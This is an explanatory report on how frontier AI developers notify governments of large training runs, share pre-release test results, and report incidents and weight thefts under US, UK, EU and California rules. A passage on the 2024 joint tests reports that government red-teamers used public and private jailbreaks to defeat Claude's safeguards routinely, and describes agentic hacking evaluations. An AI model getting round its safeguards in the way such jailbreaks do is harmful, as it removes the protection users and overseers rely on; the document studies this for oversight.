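# How AI Developers Report Model Tests, Security Breaches and Incidents to Governments

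## What AI developers report to governments, and why

The companies that build the most capable AI models give governments advance notice of large training runs, results of safety tests, reports of accidents and thefts, and intelligence about hackers. Until about 2023, governments usually first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025). Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some of these reports compulsory. The US federal government and the United Kingdom still rely mostly on voluntary reporting.

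### Models, weights, tests and system cards

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is trained on a very large amount of data and can support many different products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and the set changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and neither would make the list now. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, so California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Computation is only a proxy for what a model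 can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. Some developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish their weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, and for a company that does so, theft of the weights is about the worst possible security breach.

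A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before outsiders can use it. To test hacking, for example, a tester might set up 40 practice computers, each holding a secret string of characters that can be reached by exploiting a security flaw. The tester gives the model a command line and counts how many strings it finds. A model that finds 18 scores 45%. The tester then compares that score with those of earlier models, or of human professionals, on the same exercises. More attempts or better tools may raise the score, so it is closer to a minimum than a maximum. For biological weapons, nobody can safely run the real task, so testers often measure "uplift", which is how much better people do on a harmless substitute task with the model's help than without it. The science is unsettled enough that NIST, the US government's measurement agency, is taking public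 comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

Test scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how the tests were run. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, and whether the developer paid them. When developers publish this information, much of it appears in the system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Attackers can read system cards too, which is one reason governments ask for a fuller private version.

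### Who receives the reports

The main federal recipient of test results in the United States is a centre within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A separate agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), receives reports of cyber incidents and software flaws.

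The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, often before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

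The "SI" in CAISSI's name can mislead, because a federal order uses the term for artificial intelligence in general. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", outside statutes. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order keeps the old statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so an "SI incident" in a federal document may involve ordinary software. Agencies apply the order unevenly, and California's governor has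 told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### Five channels

Companies and officials use "reporting" loosely, which has legal consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI developers exchange safety information, distinguished three related terms in slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reports go only from a company to an authority, within a set time after a qualifying event. Incident response means containing the damage.

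| Channel | What the developer sends | When | Main recipients | Required or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notices | Notice that a model will pass a computing threshold; sometimes dates, expected capabilities and security measures | Before or during training | EU AI Office | Required in the EU; no general duty in US federal or UK law |
| Test results | Scores and methods, access to the model itself, or a written risk assessment | Mostly in the weeks before release | CAISSI, UK AISI, EU AI Office, Cal OES | Voluntary for CAISSI and UK AISI; the EU and California require some risk assessments |
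| Incident reports | What the model did, what harm followed or threatened, and the response | After the event, within a deadline | Cal OES, EU AI Office | Required in California and the EU, with similar laws in New York and Illinois; voluntary at US federal level |
| Breach reports | Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | After the developer detects the breach | Cal OES, EU AI Office, cyber and law enforcement agencies | Required for some breaches in California and the EU; otherwise mostly voluntary |
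| Cyber intelligence | Attackers' methods, misuse of models, software flaws that models find | Continuously | CISA and other national cyber agencies, other developers | Mostly voluntary |

The same discovery can belong in more than one row. If a developer learns that outsiders have tricked its model into helping with an intrusion, that is intelligence worth passing to other companies immediately, and it may also be an incident with a statutory reporting deadline. The Forum's slides warn against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This is a sensible concern, because a company that fears triggering a legal deadline will wait for its lawyers before it warns anyone.

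### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Most of the voluntary entries in the table come from promises that companies made within a single year. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the commitments listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information on managing risks with governments and one another. The full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, specifies sharing information on dangerous or emergent capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards.

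The promises were weaker than they sounded. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover models already on sale. They also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted the same day. Executive Order 14110 made some of the promises federal requirements that autumn, but the next administration rescinded the order.

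In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In a statement published by the UK government, participants agreed that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. They made developers responsible for designing and running safety tests, and governments responsible for the overall framework. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) at the summit. The United States founded its own at about the same time, and in April 2024 the two countries agreed to develop tests together, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports.

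The Seoul summit of May 2024 brought the number of companies making commitments to sixteen, including Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France and Samsung of South Korea. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) comes closest to a general promise to report. Companies would explain publicly how they manage severe risks, except where that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share what they held back with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain co-hosted the summit and had the best-known testing institute, but it was not the home government of any of the sixteen, so its access depended on their goodwill.

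### The case for telling governments

A developer can watch a model's abilities emerge, see its failures in internal use, and study the accounts of people who misuse it, while officials outside the company see the finished product and its system card. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of what follows from this imbalance. Public disclosure had not closed the gap either. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Those scores predate SB 53 and may well have risen.

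Reports are useful to a government only if it can act on them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how it could do so. The proposal borrows from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately and allows time to prepare a fix. Under the proposal, a developer or outside researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in a model reports it to a coordinator inside government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies with the means to respond, before the news becomes public.

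How a government can use a report depends on the risk it describes, as two hypothetical cases in the proposal show. In one, a developer finds before release that its model has a new cyberattack capability. Government and developers then use the same capability to defend critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to a freely available biology tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Human immune defenses can't be updated in a few weeks the way software can, so the report prompts slower work on countermeasures and helps officials track the trend.

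Belfield adds some less dramatic uses for early reports. Testers who know when training will end can have staff available. Police can prepare for new kinds of crime, and schools and retraining services can prepare for disruption. Officials can also check early figures for consistency, because training time, computing power, quantity of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional to one another. If a company forecasts a modest model from an enormous training run, officials can ask why.

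A longer-term argument for reporting is that it helps with what Ziosi calls an "evidence dilemma": writing rules too early may entrench the wrong measures, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Reports produce evidence in the meantime, and they burden developers less than detailed rules on how to build a model.

All of this depends on a capable recipient. Kolt and colleagues say the recipient needs security good enough to protect the reports, the technical skill to understand them, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Governments had little of this when the idea of such reporting took shape. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that no US agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by a model, so a report on that subject would have had no obvious recipient.

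### The objections

Developers' first complaint is the burden of reporting. Belfield replies that a company about to spend heavily on a training run already has its dates, computing budget and test plans on file, so passing them on adds little work. This is convincing for facts a company already holds, but less so for incidents, where engineers must first work out what happened while lawyers consider what the company is admitting. Reporting also costs the recipient money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. If definitions are vague, some companies will report everything to avoid liability, and others will keep quiet because they doubt that legal protections cover them.

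Leaks are a harder problem, because the most useful reports would also do the most harm if they leaked. A description of how a company guards its weights, for example, would help a thief. Belfield proposes that the company say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell only the government which level of protection it has reached and how. Those details could then leak from the government's own computers. Bommasani and colleagues write that disclosure to government carries little risk if the government can show good security practices.

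The same division partly addresses the concern about trade secrets. A rival could use training dates and computing budgets to work out when a model is coming and what it cost. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers share development details only with government, but share findings about risks and safeguards with independent experts as well, and with other developers that contribute their own reports. They admit that the boundary is blurry. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safety measure and a selling point.

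The last objection is that a duty to notify could become a duty to wait for permission, making notices the first step towards licensing. Officials have tried to calm this fear. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said of AI models in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives the government access to models before release, but through a voluntary framework, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should have no regulatory role, because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

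The fear still has some basis. Kolt and colleagues list better-designed regulation as one purpose of reporting, and Ziosi expects that many governments will want assurance about safety tests "before they allow models to be deployed", which is close to requiring a licence. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both let a developer release a general-purpose model without an official's prior approval. But an official who has read an alarming test result will find it hard to do nothing, and companies know this when they decide how much to report.

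## Notices of large training runs

A training notice is the earliest report a government can receive about a model. It arrives before anyone has tested the model, so the rules that require it rely on an estimate of how much computation training will take.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

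C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models N counts only the "active" ones.

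Take a model with a trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

Pre-training, the first stage of training, might use 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 10% short of California's threshold of 10^26. Developers usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. If reinforcement learning adds 15%, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26, which passes California's threshold too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts the addition because its definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run.

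A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them would need 84 days to pre-train the example model, and the run would pass the EU threshold on its tenth day.

Neither method is exact, and EU guidance allows a 30% margin of error. For the example model's pre-training, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The whole range is far above the EU threshold but includes California's, so an honest error could determine whether California's law applies.

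### The US reporting system of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on large training runs. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether US industry can meet national defence needs.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they guarded them, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data,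 such as DNA. These biological models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At half its theoretical speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so officials could use these reports to see who was able to train a frontier model, whether or not the owner had announced a plan to do so. The order required the department to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

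The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), which would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
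2. The bureau would reply with questions about the company's training plans, security, model weights and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a submission was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with no further plans would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop writing.

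The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, which is very little compared with the work of training a frontier model.

The legal basis shaped the bureau's reasoning. The bureau argued that arms manufacturers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It presented the risk that terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon as something the "defense industrial base" had to prepare for. This was a roundabout way to justify an early-warning system, but it let the administration start collecting reports without waiting for Congress.

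The reporting system was easy to abolish. The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 14409 did not restore training notices, because it selects models by their cyber capabilities.

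### The European duty to notify

The EU's requirement is set by statute. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classifies such models as posing "systemic risk". Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, two weeks before the duty took effect, the Commission expects companies to estimate the total before pre-training begins, because they allocate chips well before a large run. A notice can therefore be due before training starts.

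The developer submits a short notice that gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the number. For the example model with its planned reinforcement learning, the estimate would be 1.0 × 10^26. The developer sends the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform also used for incident reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

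A developer may argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, for example by forecasting benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. It cannot argue that its safeguards will make a highly capable model safe, because the European Commission considers safeguards a way to manage the risk and does not accept them as evidence that the risk is absent. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it tells the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak objection does not delay them.

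The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act, but they did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

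The Act still leaves a large gap, because a company that trained its strongest model purely for its own research, with no plan to sell it in Europe, would have no clear duty to notify the Commission. The Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market. The Commission's FAQ extends this to some internal uses, such as running a model as an essential part of a service to customers.

### California's threshold without a notice

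SB 53 does not require a developer to notify anyone of a training run. It uses compute only to define which companies it covers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and it must report critical safety incidents from then on. But Cal OES may not know this has happened. The first sign could be the document that the developer must publish when it releases the model or, for a large developer, a periodic summary of the risks from using its models internally.

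This is an odd omission, because the developer has to calculate the figure anyway to know whether the law applies to it.

### Notices that companies have filed

The January 2024 survey is the best evidence of actual reporting in the United States. In September 2024, the bureau wrote that it had collected information from companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. It did not name them or publish their answers, which the Defense Production Act generally protects from disclosure. It noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the answers must have been mainly about plans.

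The numbers should be larger in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office therefore already had some idea which developers had such models, either from notices or from its own research.

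Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets. Researchers could compare this list with their own estimates of training compute and point out any missing models, which nobody outside government could do with the American survey.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the US proposal's computing thresholds. Compute measures what goes into a model, and two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models because one has better data or training methods. A fixed threshold will therefore cover some unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones.

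The EU's threshold already covers many models that are no longer exceptional. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

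If developers only have to send a short notice when a model passes the threshold, a threshold that covers 30 ordinary models adds little work. In the EU, they must also test the model, manage its risks and report incidents, which is why companies and governments care where the threshold is set. The EU could keep a low threshold for notices and set a higher one for the heavier duties.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and better training methods make it more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. The example model took 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train. Matching its ability would take 2.25 × 10^25 after two years and about 5.6 × 10^24 after four. The last figure is below both the EU and California thresholds. The newest frontier models would probably still be above both, since their developers keep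 using more compute. A compute threshold therefore tracks the frontier reasonably well, but it works badly for abilities that stay dangerous however old they are, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

Distillation is a faster way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under EU guidance, the developer can leave out the compute that trained the teacher but must count the compute the teacher used to write the text, unless that text is publicly available. Suppose the student has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. If a trillion-parameter teacher writes a tenth of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10^24. The total is half the EU threshold,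 so the developer does not have to notify. If the teacher writes all the tokens, the total is 2.3 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. The rule is hard to apply when the teacher belongs to a rival, because the student's developer may not know how large the teacher is.

The rules leave another gap when a company modifies someone else's model. The Commission's FAQ says that the company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third of the pre-training compute is 3 × 10^25 operations. Another company could use almost that much compute to improve the model, nearly three times the amount that triggers a notice for a new model, and apparently owe no notice of its own.

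Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is only a partial remedy, because somebody must first find out that the model is dangerous, and by then it may have been on sale for months. Compute is still the only one of these measures that a developer can know before training starts, and no critic has an equally simple replacement for that purpose. It makes sense to use compute for early notices and to rely on tests once the model exists.

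### Follow-up and advance notice

An official can infer very little about danger from a company's plan to use 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the American proposal, the notice would therefore have triggered detailed questions, with deadlines for the answers. The EU notice does not start such an exchange, though the AI Office can request more information and, since August 2026, demand access to a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The unit cannot closely examine each of the tens of models above the threshold, and a compute figure alone does little to help it decide which to examine first.

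Proposals for advance notice would set fixed dates for notices and require more information in them. If a company decided on 10 January to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 June, the American proposal would have required it to notify the bureau by 15 January, and officials could have had its security plans well before training began. Under the EU rule, the notice would be due by 24 January if the company accepted that it knew the size of the run on the day it decided. If it put off its formal estimate until 31 May, it could argue that the deadline was 14 June, two weeks into training. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company knew the size of a run. Fixed quarterly dates would largely remove that argument, though a company could still delay its decision until just after one of them.

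The most useful additions would be the expected end date, which Belfield wants so that testers can plan, and the security arrangements. Security details are useful only if they arrive early, because if protection is weak, someone may already have copied the weights by the time the run ends.

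## Government testing of models before release

An estimate of training compute gives officials a rough idea of a model's size. To find out what the model can do, they have to run it, and before release only the developer can give them access. They need a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive its replies, and enough time to use it, but they don't need the weights.

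### The agreements of 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It would also suggest safety improvements to the companies and work with its British counterpart on recommendations (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so either company could have withheld a model without breaking the law.

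That autumn the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, but the institutes described both exercises in unusual detail. They tested the models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from answering harmful requests.

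### How the testers worked

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the procedure in their technical report on Claude:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They corrected the instructions and the test software.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

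In the hacking and programming tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The test software gave the model a description of the task and the tools, and the model proposed a command. The software ran the command on an isolated computer, added the output to the record and sent the full record back to the model for its next action.

The US institute tested o1 on 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. The model had ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the institute's main score counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure, called Pass@10, is generous. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The measure suits hacking, though, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.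 Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret US government networks, read the transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

The biology tests were less like real misuse. The US institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection that covers practical research tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. When testers gave it biology software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, an ability that testing without the software would not have shown. UK AISI withheld its biology findings.

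### What the scores meant

The table's figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for o1's score of 46% on the British hacking challenges, which comes from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). NIST's summary gives that score as 36%, which is also Claude's score in the earlier exercise and may be a copying error.

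| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

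On the 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, the standard error on o1's score is about eight percentage points, so the ten-point lead is weak evidence by itself. But o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. This is more useful to an official than the percentages because it identifies a particular skill that the new model has and the older ones lack.

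The table also shows how much scores depend on the test. The institutes compared o1 with the same four models, in the same versions, that they had tested in the Claude exercise. Yet those models' best score on the apprentice-level hacking challenges rose from 36% to 46%, and their best score at improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to 49%. These differences must have come from the test software, the choice of tasks or chance. To find out whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, a government therefore has to retest the old one at the same time, which uses up scarce days of access.

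Both reports probably understated what the models could do. The institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person, and they expected users to find better techniques after release. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. It also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The copy that a developer supplies for government testing may therefore be less capable than the released product or have fewer safeguards.

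### What developers did with the findings

The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before release. The companies could then fix the problems, postpone the release or go ahead. The institutes had no power to approve or reject a model, and both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release.

In tests of Claude's safeguards, the US institute used public "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and defeated the model's built-in protections in most cases. UK AISI also used private jailbreaks and could defeat the protections routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway. That decision was more defensible because other companies' models had the same weakness and a developer can add protections outside the model. But because a model can fail these tests without any consequence, they serve only as advice, and the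 public should not treat them as certifying that a model is safe.

The public also got the results late. The institutes published their findings on Claude four weeks after its release and those on o1 after 13 days. OpenAI mentioned in o1's system card that two governments had tested the model but left out their findings, noting that the tests were "not included in this report".

Longer cooperation has had clearer benefits. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, which helped the company strengthen the system. NIST (2025) credits the same collaboration with concrete security improvements at OpenAI. These accounts come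 from the participants, who have an interest in presenting the work as a success. Still, a short test can realistically aim to find specific vulnerabilities that engineers can fix, though not to prove that none remain.

### The agreements of 2026

In May 2026, the US centre, by then called CAISI, signed further agreements to review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, at a time when officials were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

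*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which runs the American tests, as a group that draws staff from several departments and can respond quickly. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model did badly. The article also reported that the White House was considering an order requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

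### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an AI order that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*, the draft would have asked for access to the most capable models 90 days before wider release, and the order he signed on 2 June cut this to at most 30 days.

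Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process. It has four parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others, decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count. The agencies measure those abilities with a classified benchmark and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
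3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks and insiders.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Because the benchmark is classified, a company can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it could with a computing threshold, so it has to approach the government to find out. Officials may then tell the company that its model is covered without explaining what the model did, because the process requires them to share information only "as appropriate". Coverage also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered, though TRAINS could still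 test it under a separate agreement.

### When the 30 days begin

The executive order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm A&O Shearman reads it the same way in *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The government therefore gets access before the partners do, and the order sets no date for public release. Press accounts describe the timing differently. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the 30 days run up to the public release, while Breaking Defense (2026) says the government and the trusted partners both get access 30 days before the public release.

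If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September under the order. On JURIST's reading, its access would not begin until 2 October, a day after the banks got theirs. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, so on that reading the government's access period would never have begun, because there was no public release to count back from.

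Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government only a weekend would still comply with the order's wording. If a developer released a covered model directly to the public without first releasing it to partners, the order would not make clear which date to count back from.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 4 August, quoted a White House official as saying that the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline and were discussing the next steps. Outsiders cannot easily track how the framework is used, because the benchmark is classified and the government has withheld the framework documents. For example, US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, but that access could have come through the framework, Anthropic's older agreement with the Commerce Department, or some other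 arrangement.

### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic also had a dispute with Britain over Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to UK AISI before release. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The UK Cabinet Office said that cooperation with Anthropic continued and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

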